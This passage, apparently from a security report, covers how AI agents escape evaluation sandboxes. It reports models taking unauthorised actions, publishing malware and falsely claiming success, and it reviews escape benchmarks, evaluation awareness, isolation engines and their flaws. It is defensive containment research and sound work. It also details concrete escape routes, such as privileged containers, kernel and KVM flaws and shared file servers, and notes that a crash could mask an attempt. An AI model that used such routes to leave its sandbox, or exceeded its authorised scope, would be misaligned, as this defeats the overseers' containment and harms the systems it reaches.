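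Opus 4.7 responded better to changes in the test, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented that incident even with the connection open. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Judging by AISI's figures, the choice of model also seems to have mattered. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in 44 runs. All seven models had internet access. The comparison is rough because some prompts were faulty and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Less capable models may also have stayed in scope only because they couldn't think of or carry out anything more ambitious.

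The incidents at Irregular are poor evidence about whether these models could escape a properly sealed sandbox. The models didn't need to escape one, and they broke into their victims' systems with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Irregular says most frontier models could easily have exploited the real site that shared its fictional company's name. The Hugging Face case is much better evidence of the ability to escape, because OpenAI had not left a connection open.

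## How often models escape containers in tests

Controlled tests are better evidence of how often a model can escape than real incidents are, because the testers know what weakness is present and can repeat the attempt. In a real incident, nobody knows how many chances the model had or how difficult it was to escape. The most detailed public test of container escapes is SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers from the University of Oxford and AISI published in 2026.

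### A sandbox inside a sandbox

In Marchand and colleagues' design, each attempt runs in a container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine's file system holds the flag, which nothing inside the container should be able to read. A model that submits the flag has escaped the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the computer that runs the test. The testers give the model a command line and tell it that it is in a container and must escape, but they do not tell it which weakness they have put there.

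Checking for the flag matters because some models wrongly report success. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of the failed attempts that the team examined.

Of the 18 tasks, 4 concern orchestration, 8 the container runtime and its settings, and 6 the kernel. Each task uses a publicly known weakness, and the team wrote a working solution for each to confirm that it could be solved. One expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others, rating independently, largely agreed.

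| Level | Tasks | Time a security professional would need | Typical weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Privileged container, exposed Docker socket | High |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | Account or container with too many permissions | High |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | The runc flaws of 2019 and 2024, older kernel flaws | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Older Kubernetes flaws | None |
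| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | Harder kernel and runtime flaws | None |

### First results and the update

In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The margin of error for the top two was about ten percentage points either way, so the gap between them is too small to be meaningful.

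These averages combine very different results. At level 3, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 14 of 35 attempts (40%). Its overall rate implies about 44 successes in 90 attempts, which leaves about 30 successes for the 30 attempts at the six easiest tasks. It therefore escaped from badly misconfigured containers almost every time, and never escaped at level 4 or 5.

Within two months of publishing the first results, the team tested several newer models and raised the token limit to 100 million. Anthropic announced one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. It solved every task at least once, including the five that no earlier model had solved.

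The paper makes this jump look larger than it was by comparing Mythos Preview's 100%, the share of tasks it solved at least once, with the share of individual attempts in which Opus 4.5 succeeded. It also gives Opus 4.5's share as 56% without explaining why the first round's figure was 49%. The 49% is the better figure to use because it comes with a stated setup and margin of error.

Mythos Preview failed to escape in 14 attempts. If it also had five attempts at each task, it escaped in 76 of 90 attempts, or 84%. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 escaped in 64–67%. These three are a fairer comparison than Opus 4.5 because they had the same token limit as Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview's lead over them is still large.

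### Token budgets, cost and hints

The steady rise in success with each tenfold increase in tokens is an average over many flaws. On any one flaw, a model may make no visible progress until it has used a great many tokens. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at 100,000 tokens, for example, does not rule out a vulnerability. A lab that tests its own sandbox with a small token budget could therefore declare it safe too early.

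Many first-round attempts cost about $1. At the same prices, an attempt that used the full 100 million tokens might cost only tens of dollars. Most successful escapes took fewer than 25 messages between the model and the harness, so staff who check a run only occasionally would probably miss one.

In another experiment, the team told the models which vulnerability was present. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, which suggests that they spent much of their early effort finding the vulnerability. With more tokens, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

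A public advisory can act as a hint of this kind. On July 19, OpenAI's agents recognised that a kernel had a recently published flaw and adapted an existing exploit, so they didn't have to find a flaw themselves.

### Crashes and unintended routes

In the longer attempts, models sometimes crashed their own sandbox while trying an exploit and could not continue, a problem the first round had not revealed. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Attacks on the kernel tended to crash the whole virtual machine, while attacks on the runtime tended to crash only the container.

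Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, partly because it would attract attention in real use. Whether it would depends on the lab, because a harness that treats crashes as technical faults and restarts the run would give the model another try. Labs should therefore investigate unexplained crashes as possible escape attempts, especially on hosts where many containers share a kernel. The crashes also make scores on hard tasks difficult to interpret. Success on these tasks levelled off as token use grew, but the team attributes much of this to broken sandboxes, so the models may not have reached the limit of their ability.

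Models found four unintended routes to the flag during development, two of which used kernel flaws rather than default credentials. The team had included those flaws by accident, because the old kernel it installed for one flaw also contained others. In one case, Opus 4.5 checked the kernel version and used Dirty COW, a well-known flaw from 2016, although the testers had provided a ready-made exploit for the intended flaw.

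These four routes are probably closer than the official tasks to what a lab should expect, since nobody put them there on purpose. The sandboxing specialists who built the test missed them. But all four relied on public knowledge, so a thorough check of default passwords and kernel versions could have found them.

### Why a pass rate is not an escape probability

SandboxEscapeBench makes escape easier than it should be in a well-run lab. The testers plant a flaw, nobody defends the system, and the prompt tells the model to escape by any means necessary. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI's account of the first round, reports that every successful escape used a vulnerability that was already public. The benchmark excludes hypervisor escapes.

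The chance of an escape in an ordinary run is roughly a product of three probabilities:

P(escape) = P(the model tries) × P(a usable flaw is present) × P(success, if both are true)

The benchmark sets the first two to 1 and estimates the third for 18 chosen flaws. A fully patched and well-configured system should have none of these flaws. The danger then comes from flaws that nobody has published or fixed, and a score on old flaws is only indirect evidence of how well a model can find new ones.

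Putting a pass rate into the formula for repeated attempts would also be wrong. A lab's machines usually share the same kernel and settings, so a given flaw is present on all of them or on none. A capable model may need only a few attempts to exploit a flaw that is present, but even a thousand attempts will fail if the flaw is absent.

Mythos Preview could solve every task in SandboxEscapeBench, but it found no novel exploits when outside testers gave it a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, reports both results.

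That result is encouraging, but it covers one sandbox and a model from April. In September, Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

The benchmark may also underestimate what models can do, because its agents had no search tool, long-term memory or separate planning system, any of which might have improved their scores.

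### Ability and inclination

A test of whether models can escape a container may also partly measure whether they are willing to try. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened its skill as an agent, but part of the low score is probably due to reluctance. GPT-5.2 stopped working before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures, while Opus 4.5 never stopped early. About 46% of GPT-5.2's attempts also contained language that resembled a refusal, often tied to a request for authorisation.

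Anthropic has tried to measure models' inclination to escape directly. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Something outside the sandbox, such as a password or a file, would help the model finish. The prompt includes no instruction or permission to leave. A second, sealed sandbox surrounds the first.

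*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from Siren, which has more than 1,700 scenarios, and from a separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800. The separate test measured how often models used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from misaligned use, which means using what is outside in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows.

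| Model | Used outside material (separate test) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The range in the last three rows covers all the newest models together. These models seldom misused what they found outside, but they still reached outside in 21–32% of Siren's scenarios. This rate also matters to a lab whose sandbox is supposed to be closed, because reaching outside means that containment has failed.

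Mythos 5's high rates fit its record, since it published malware on PyPI during a test at Irregular. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is much less inclined to leave its sandbox but better at finding vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark. Mozilla found that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans for new vulnerabilities. A falling escape rate in tests like Siren therefore doesn't show that a weaker sandbox would be enough.

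The 3.1% figure warrants caution. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes O'Rahilly as saying that Anthropic added training against this kind of rule-breaking, which could be a main cause of the improvement. Such training may work less well in situations that look unlike the test.

Mythos 5.2 may also behave differently when it suspects a test. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that this suspicion had influenced one of the model's choices. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest that Claude acts more responsibly when it thinks a situation is real. If so, the test would overstate the problem. Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI attack only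 partly support this, because Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The figures also describe finished models, but labs test unfinished ones too. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Even at a rate of 3.1%, a model would use outside material in about 310 of 10,000 similarly tempting runs. Anthropic says its scenarios measure behaviour under pressure and do not predict how often escapes happen in real use. A model can also leave its sandbox without a hostile aim. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models do so "helpfully", to finish a task.

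In Siren, the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models reached outside the sandbox. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six explicit rules reduced this by 68–96%. One rule told the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not received. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23–26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points.

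Clear rules take little effort to write, so a lab has little reason to leave them out. But they help least in tests of hacking ability, where the danger is greatest, because those tests have to ask the model to search hard and break into things.

### A network without planted flaws

On December 1, 2026, AISI published a test that avoids one of SandboxEscapeBench's main limits. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, as a simulated company network with no intentionally planted route for an attacker. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it, with design help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time.

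GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the incomplete twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The models began with more access than AISI had intended, so the perfect scores may overstate how often they would succeed from the planned starting point. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures suggest that the access alone was not enough.

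Those failures give a lab little reassurance. The agents in the July attack got out of OpenAI's sandbox through previously unknown flaws, and about 5% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model behind the other agents may have found the flaws, but a weaker agent can use what a stronger one finds if they share a message board.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded more cautiously that the observed abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, because "hardened" can describe very different systems. A company network has far more machines, accounts and services than a minimal sandbox, and a mistake in any of them may let an attacker in. The cluster around a lab's sandboxes, with its package servers and stored credentials, is more like the company network.

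## Stronger isolation with gVisor and microVMs

SandboxEscapeBench reports escape rates for ordinary containers, which can't be carried over to gVisor or microVMs. Both put a second kernel between the model's commands and the host's kernel, so a model that compromises the second kernel must still get past other barriers before it controls the host.

### Opening a file in three designs

When a model runs a program that opens a file of task data in an ordinary container, runc has already finished its work, and the system call goes to the host's kernel. The kernel applies the container's seccomp filter, looks up the path, checks permissions and any AppArmor or SELinux rules, and returns a file descriptor. A single exploitable flaw in this kernel code can give the model control of the host.

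gVisor, which Google develops, replaces runc with a runtime called runsc. It intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out and passes it to the Sentry, a userspace kernel that reimplements much of Linux in an ordinary process. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes two ways of intercepting calls. The systrap mode uses seccomp, while the KVM mode uses the processor's virtualization features but does not start a guest kernel. In both modes, the Sentry answers the program. A separate process, the Gofer, handles access to files on the host. Each container has its own Sentry and Gofer.

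An attacker must first find a flaw in the Sentry to reach the host. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in Linux's C code. An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls a process with few privileges and a limited set of system calls. The attacker then normally needs another flaw, in the host's kernel or in the Gofer, to take over the machine.

Firecracker uses a virtual machine instead. Agache and colleagues introduced its design in a 2020 paper, which recent work on agent sandboxes such as *Airlock* (2026) cites. According to *SideKernel* (2026), AWS Lambda, AWS Fargate, and the agent-sandbox platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox all use Firecracker.

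In a Firecracker microVM, the program's call goes to a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. This guest kernel looks up the path, checks permissions and returns the descriptor, so the host's kernel never receives a request to open that file. If the data isn't in memory yet, the guest kernel requests it from a virtual disk. Firecracker, a small monitor program on the host, receives this request through memory it shares with the guest and reads the data from a disk image. The monitor has a much simpler job than a kernel because it supplies only a few virtual devices.

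A model that takes over the guest kernel controls only its own virtual machine. To escape, it must next exploit a flaw in Firecracker's device code, which gives it control of the Firecracker process on the host. A seccomp filter and a companion program called the jailer restrict what that process can do, so the model would normally need another flaw to take over the host.

Firecracker depends on KVM, the host kernel's virtual machine code, so an attacker can use a flaw in KVM to bypass these steps. A guest's ordinary system calls don't reach the host's kernel, but the guest still causes KVM's code to run, so *SideKernel* is wrong to argue that the kernel is unreachable from a microVM.

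Cloud Hypervisor is another monitor that uses KVM, with more features than Firecracker. Kata Containers replaces runc under Kubernetes and starts each pod in a small virtual machine, using a monitor such as Cloud Hypervisor or the older and larger QEMU. A lab can therefore keep its Kubernetes setup and still give each test its own kernel. However, Kata can share files with the guest through a file server on the host. When a test opens a shared file, the guest kernel forwards the request to that server, which opens the real file. An attacker can target the server as well as the monitor and KVM.

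### Five products compared

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products that run AI-generated code, each with a different engine (the underlying software that isolates the code). In their threat model, taken from AISI's sandboxing guidance, an operator runs hostile code on its own trusted machines. They did not study timing leaks, attacks on orchestration software or attacks between customers who share a machine, and they did not try to exploit unpublished flaws.

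This mostly fits a lab that tests its own models, but after the July incident, a lab also has to worry about attacks between sandboxes and on the cluster's control plane, which the study doesn't cover.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed every product on the same kind of Linux server with default settings. They measured how much of the kernel each product exposes, what it reveals about the host, and which extra protections an operator can add. They also used public records to compare the products' past vulnerabilities, delays in installing fixes, and fuzzing (automatically feeding a program unusual inputs to find bugs).

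| Product | Engine | System calls the engine may use | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Protections an operator cannot add, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gvisor | gVisor | 84 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| e2b | Firecracker | 55 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | No filter | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| daytona | runc | No filter | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Filtered, number not measured | 12 | 1 | 0 |

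For gVisor and Firecracker, the system-call figure shows how many different system calls an attacker could make to the host's kernel after taking over the Sentry or the monitor. Both limits are strict compared with Docker's default filter, which allows 361 system calls unconditionally and which daytona turns off. Cloud Hypervisor filters 32 of its 33 threads, but the researchers could not read how many calls the filter allows.

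The engines used fewer system calls than their filters allow. In one test, a Python program loaded two common data libraries 100 times. Cloud Hypervisor made 8 kinds of system call to the host, Firecracker 13, libkrun 25, the Sentry 41 and the runc container 62.

The 14 risky features are parts of Linux that past exploits have used, such as its packet-filter language BPF, its fast input/output interface io_uring, and user namespaces. gVisor has a low count partly because the Sentry does not implement some of them. A reachable feature is exploitable only if the kernel has a usable flaw there.

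These counts refer to different kernels. A reachable feature in daytona belongs to the host's kernel, while one in a microVM usually belongs to the guest kernel, where exploiting it would give the attacker only the guest. The 12 features in arrakis are therefore not worse than the 11 in daytona. The configuration of e2b's guest is a more likely explanation for its low count than Firecracker's strict filter, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov credit. That filter restricts the monitor's calls to the host and cannot stop a program from using its own guest kernel.

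The designs differ more clearly in what they leak about the host. daytona revealed the host's exact kernel version, processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers, among other details. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware product name, and arrakis revealed the processor model. The kernel version is probably the most useful of these to a model, because it helps identify published flaws that might work, like the one OpenAI's agents used on July 19. A microVM reports its guest kernel's version, and gVisor reports an artificial one, "4.19.0-gvisor", which hides the host's version but reveals the type of sandbox.

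### Why the study does not rank the products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their results into a single score. The right weights depend on the operator, who might care more about escapes than about leaks. Some measures also mean different things in different designs. For example, gVisor applies four of the seven extra protections by default and e2b only two, but gVisor relies on them for its basic isolation, while e2b adds them to a virtual machine.

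The products' order also depends on the measure. daytona does badly on isolation but receives runc's fixes promptly, whereas arrakis and self-hosted e2b isolate code better but were running old engine versions. The researchers had not yet audited each product's full configuration, and they expect the missing results could reverse an overall ranking.

They do rate the products on individual concerns, and gVisor is the only one that meets, without a caveat, their standard for resisting escapes. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, instead calls a hardware boundary with few virtual devices the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

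*Tracekit Box* judges the designs by their architecture. The study's rating also depends on the public record, because an engine gets a full pass only if it has had no escape-class CVE in the past two years and has either continuous fuzzing or a strict filter. gVisor's advantage over Firecracker in this rating therefore depends heavily on how informative a CVE count is.

### Two years of published flaws

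The study counts CVEs from May 20, 2024, to May 20, 2026. Its escape class includes flaws that could lead to an escape, even if nobody has published a complete exploit.

| Software | CVEs | Escape class | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | None |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | 2 information leaks, 1 flaw confined to the sandbox |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 1 leak of host files |
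| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not classified | Not classified |

Three of runc's four flaws are the ones from November 2025, and the study describes the fourth as a limited escape. CVE-2025-2713, the most recent of gVisor's three flaws, let an ordinary user inside the sandbox read restricted files. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* explains that a process briefly ran with permissions similar to root's.

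The kernel's total includes many bugs that don't allow an escape, because Linux's developers assign CVEs to a very wide range of bug fixes. Many of the bugs are in drivers or features that a sandbox cannot use. But the total is still a reason to keep a model away from the host's kernel. Copy Fail, for example, directly threatened hosts that ran ordinary containers. In a microVM, the same flaw would affect the guest kernel, and the study indicates that gVisor largely avoids it.

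CVE-2026-5747 is the more serious of the two Firecracker flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a virtual-device component that could write outside its allotted memory, which might let a user with root in the guest crash the monitor or run code on the host. Running code on the host would also require conditions such as a custom guest kernel or certain snapshot settings. The component is optional and off by default. The flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.7. Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of no complete published exploit.

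The optional component can make disks and networks faster, so a lab might turn it on without considering the extra code it exposes. A lab that needs the speed should at least install the fixed version.

The other Firecracker flaw, CVE-2026-1386, is in the jailer, which is supposed to contain an attacker who has already escaped the virtual machine. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a user could make the jailer overwrite host files in versions up to 1.13.1 and in 1.14.0. AWS fixed this in 1.13.2 and 1.14.1. The study gives the flaw a score of 6.0.

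Counting this flaw as an escape is debatable. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1386*, the attacker must be a local user on the host who can write to the jailer's folders, and the jailer must run as root. A model inside a microVM is not a local user on the host, so it would need another way onto the host first. If the flaw is not counted, gVisor's lead over Firecracker depends on one potential escape through an optional component.

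NVD's *CVE-2026-45782 Detail* (2026) describes a use-after-free in Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk, where the monitor could release memory that the host's kernel was still using. The flaw has a severity score of 8.9 and affected versions from 21.0 until the fixes in 51.2 and 52.0. It arises when the monitor handles disk requests asynchronously, which the study identifies as the default. The maintainers' advisory warns that an attacker could develop the flaw into a full escape, but the study classes it only as a potential escape because nobody had published a complete exploit.

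Cloud Hypervisor's other flaw exposed host files but didn't give an attacker control of the monitor. OSV's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026) says that in versions 34.0 to 50.0, a malicious guest could read host files that the monitor had permission to read. Those files might include a lab's credentials or the expected answers to its tests, so the monitor should run under a user account that can read little besides the sandbox's own disk.

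### Few CVEs may mean little scrutiny

A low CVE count can mean that the software has few bugs, that few people have looked for them, or that the maintainers fixed bugs without requesting CVEs. The study therefore leaves libkrun out of its CVE ranking. libkrun has no published CVEs, but the researchers also found no public fuzzing or academic security study of it, so they treat its risk as unknown.

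gVisor's record is more informative because a public service fuzzes it continuously. Its count has a different weakness. gVisor's maintainers often release a fix months before publishing a CVE, and some bugs that fuzzing finds may never receive one. This is good for users who update often, but it makes the software look less flawed than it was.

Firecracker's public repository includes no fuzzer. AWS probably runs its own tests, but outsiders can't see how thorough they are. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the virtual disk, but its public checks only compile them. The memory error in that disk lasted until a member of the Qubes OS security team found it by hand.

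Researchers now use AI models to look for flaws in this isolation software. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting CVE-2026-5747. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the memory of a host process. The model could easily have used it to crash the host but did not produce a working escape.

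Go and Rust, the language of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, reduce the number of places where memory errors can occur but do not eliminate them. Memory-safe languages allow exceptions for code that must handle memory directly, and every monitor needs some code of this kind. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found with the model in all kinds of software were still unpatched, so CVE counts from that spring could not include most of them.

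This weakens the case for choosing gVisor over Firecracker based on their recent records. The case for gVisor over an ordinary runc container is stronger, because gVisor's architecture makes a flaw in one of the host's many system calls harder to reach.

### KVM flaws since the study

The CVE table also understates the risk to microVMs because it counts KVM's flaws under the Linux kernel. Two serious KVM flaws became public soon after the study.

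The first, CVE-2026-53359 or Januscape, became public on July 6, 2026. It involves nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the flaw affects Intel and AMD processors and that a public demonstration crashed the host from inside a guest. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* says an attacker with high privileges in the guest might also be able to run code on the host. According to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, the flaw had existed for 16 years and there were no known attacks using it. The payment in the headline of Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) shows how valuable such a flaw is.

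In August, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561, in the same area of KVM. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim demonstrated an exploit that could run commands on the host as root. The public evidence for the Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor flaws is weaker because they had no complete published exploit. To exploit Zapscape, an attacker must control the kernel of a guest with access to nested virtualization. The main Linux kernel has a fix that distributions can add to their own versions.

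Both flaws require nested virtualization, so turning it off protects an unpatched host. Few evaluation tasks need to start their own virtual machines. A lab can run those tasks on separate hosts and keep nested virtualization off everywhere else.

### Product settings that undo the protection

arrakis had the feature on by default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a program in its sandbox could open the device that controls KVM. They sent it three read-only queries and got real answers, which confirmed that the device worked. They did not create a virtual machine or demonstrate an escape, and could not tell whether the developers had intended this access.

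In May, the finding was a warning about unnecessary exposure. Januscape and Zapscape made it more urgent because arrakis gave untrusted code the access both flaws require. The default arrakis sandbox also ran programs as root. A lab using arrakis should check whether its version still has these defaults, and should disable nested virtualization on the host instead of relying on permissions inside the guest.

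daytona's main problem is a line in its own code that makes every sandbox a privileged container. This turns off Docker's default seccomp filter and AppArmor, and it prevents the operator from using user namespaces or a setting that stops programs from gaining new privileges. daytona also offers no way to limit the number of processes in a sandbox. An operator who wants any of these five protections has to change daytona's source code. runc itself supports all of them.

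The researchers did not try to escape from daytona, but privileged containers were among the easiest to escape in SandboxEscapeBench. The study's result for daytona therefore reflects an unusually weak container. A carefully configured runc container would do better on several of the study's measures, but it would still share the host's kernel.

Kata has had a similar problem with the service that shares files between host and guest. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) describes a flaw, scored 9.2 for severity, in one of Kata's runtimes before version 3.31.0. The runtime started the file server as root and turned off the server's sandbox and system-call filter. An attacker with root in the guest could use the server to become root on the host. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* notes that the flaw worked with both QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, so changing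 the monitor would not have helped.

GitLab also lists a Kata flaw that could allow an escape through pod settings users could control by default. The attacker needed permission to create pods, so someone with a stolen harness token could have reached the host even in a cluster where every test had its own virtual machine.

The virtual machine boundary limited the effect of another Kata flaw. Docker's *CVE-2026-24834* reports that a user in a container could become root in the surrounding virtual machine when Kata used Cloud Hypervisor. The maintainers did not believe this gave access to the host or to other virtual machines.

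A shared folder is convenient for delivering task files and collecting results, but it exposes a host program that the model can attack. The Docker Sandboxes flaw on macOS also came from a shared folder. Instead, a lab can copy the task files onto the guest's virtual disk before the run. *Tracekit Box* communicates with its guests through a Firecracker device that lets the host offer only the channels it chooses. The host must still treat anything it receives as untrusted, but it has much less to process than a general file server does.

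### Speed and memory

Stronger isolation slows some kinds of work much more than others. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured gVisor under healthcare agents that ran on Kubernetes and mostly sent requests to model providers. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads had a higher overhead, about 20–40%, but these agents spent little time reading files.

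A coding test may spend much more of its time reading files. A 20–40% overhead on sequential reads slows a task by 2–4% if those reads take up 10% of its time, and by 10–20% if they take up half. Software builds also open many small files, which the sequential measurement does not cover. A lab should time its own tasks before choosing, especially if they have a time limit, because a slower sandbox could lower the model's score.

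Startup time matters most for short programs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can impose too much overhead on a Python program that runs for only 50 milliseconds. The delay would be negligible for an agent that works for hours. It would add up for a grader that starts a new sandbox for each of thousands of short programs, though the grader could save time by running several programs from the same submission in one sandbox.

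Memory can limit how many microVMs fit on a machine, because each has its own kernel and usually its own copies of recently used files. Default memory limits also vary widely. In the study, e2b and microsandbox gave each guest about half a gigabyte, while arrakis gave each about 18 gigabytes on a 64-gigabyte machine, so only three arrakis guests could use their full allocation at once. Operators can often change these limits, which don't measure the extra memory a microVM needs.

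Sharing file copies between sandboxes saves memory but can leak information. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* warns that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of host files. Sandboxes started from the same image may use the same copy in memory, and differences in access time can reveal something about another sandbox's activity. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left such leaks out of their threat model, so the two gVisor leaks in their study do not include this one.

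### Compatibility, GPUs and hardware

A microVM runs an ordinary Linux kernel, so most software works as it would on a separate machine. gVisor supports only what the Sentry implements, so programs that need io_uring or userfaultfd (a feature for handling missing memory pages) receive an error. *Sandlock* also mentions problems with build tools that depend on fine details of Linux's system calls. If a model's program fails because of these incompatibilities, the test may understate what the model can do on ordinary Linux.

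The difference between gVisor and microVMs is especially important in cyber tests. If a model's task is to exploit a Linux kernel, the test needs a real one, and gVisor's Sentry is a different program. A microVM can run a deliberately outdated guest kernel as the target while the host stays patched. The virtual machine is then the main boundary, because the model's task is to take over the guest kernel.

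The boundary is harder to keep small when a sandbox needs a GPU. Firecracker supports few virtual devices and has traditionally offered no GPU. gVisor can pass supported GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, which exposes part of that driver to the sandbox. Cloud Hypervisor can assign a whole GPU to one guest, which avoids sharing the host's driver but prevents other guests from using that GPU at the same time. The gVisor speed measurements above do not cover GPU work, so they are little help in estimating the speed of tests in which a model trains another model.

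MicroVMs also need hardware virtualization, which many rented cloud machines lack because they are virtual machines themselves. A lab can rent a whole physical server or choose a cloud machine with nested virtualization. Nested virtualization exposes the cloud provider's host to flaws such as Zapscape, but a model in one of the lab's microVMs would first have to take over the lab's rented machine to meet the published conditions for exploiting Zapscape. This is much safer than arrakis's default, which gave the model's own sandbox access to nested virtualization.

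gVisor's systrap mode works without hardware virtualization, so it suits labs that rent ordinary cloud machines. The provider's hypervisor then surrounds the whole machine, and a separate Sentry surrounds each test. But the tests still share the rented machine's Linux kernel, and a model that gets past its Sentry and takes over that kernel can reach all the others. A lab can limit the damage by putting fewer tests on each machine and keeping the most capable models on machines of their own.

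## Vetting dependencies when the model is the adversary

gVisor and Firecracker are dependencies too, as are the images and packages that a lab runs inside them. Software companies have standard tools for vetting dependencies, which they developed mainly to catch outsiders who tamper with packages. Those tools protected some users from attacks that hit AI developers in 2026. They do much less against a model that looks for honest mistakes in genuine software.

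### What the standard tools check

A lockfile lists every package a program needs, directly or indirectly, with an exact version and a digest for each. The installer stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its digest. Recording only the version is weaker. PyPI used to accept new files for old releases, so an attacker with a stolen credential could have added a malicious file to a version that many projects already trusted. Willison quotes PyPI's July 2026 announcement that it now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no attacker who had exploited the old policy.

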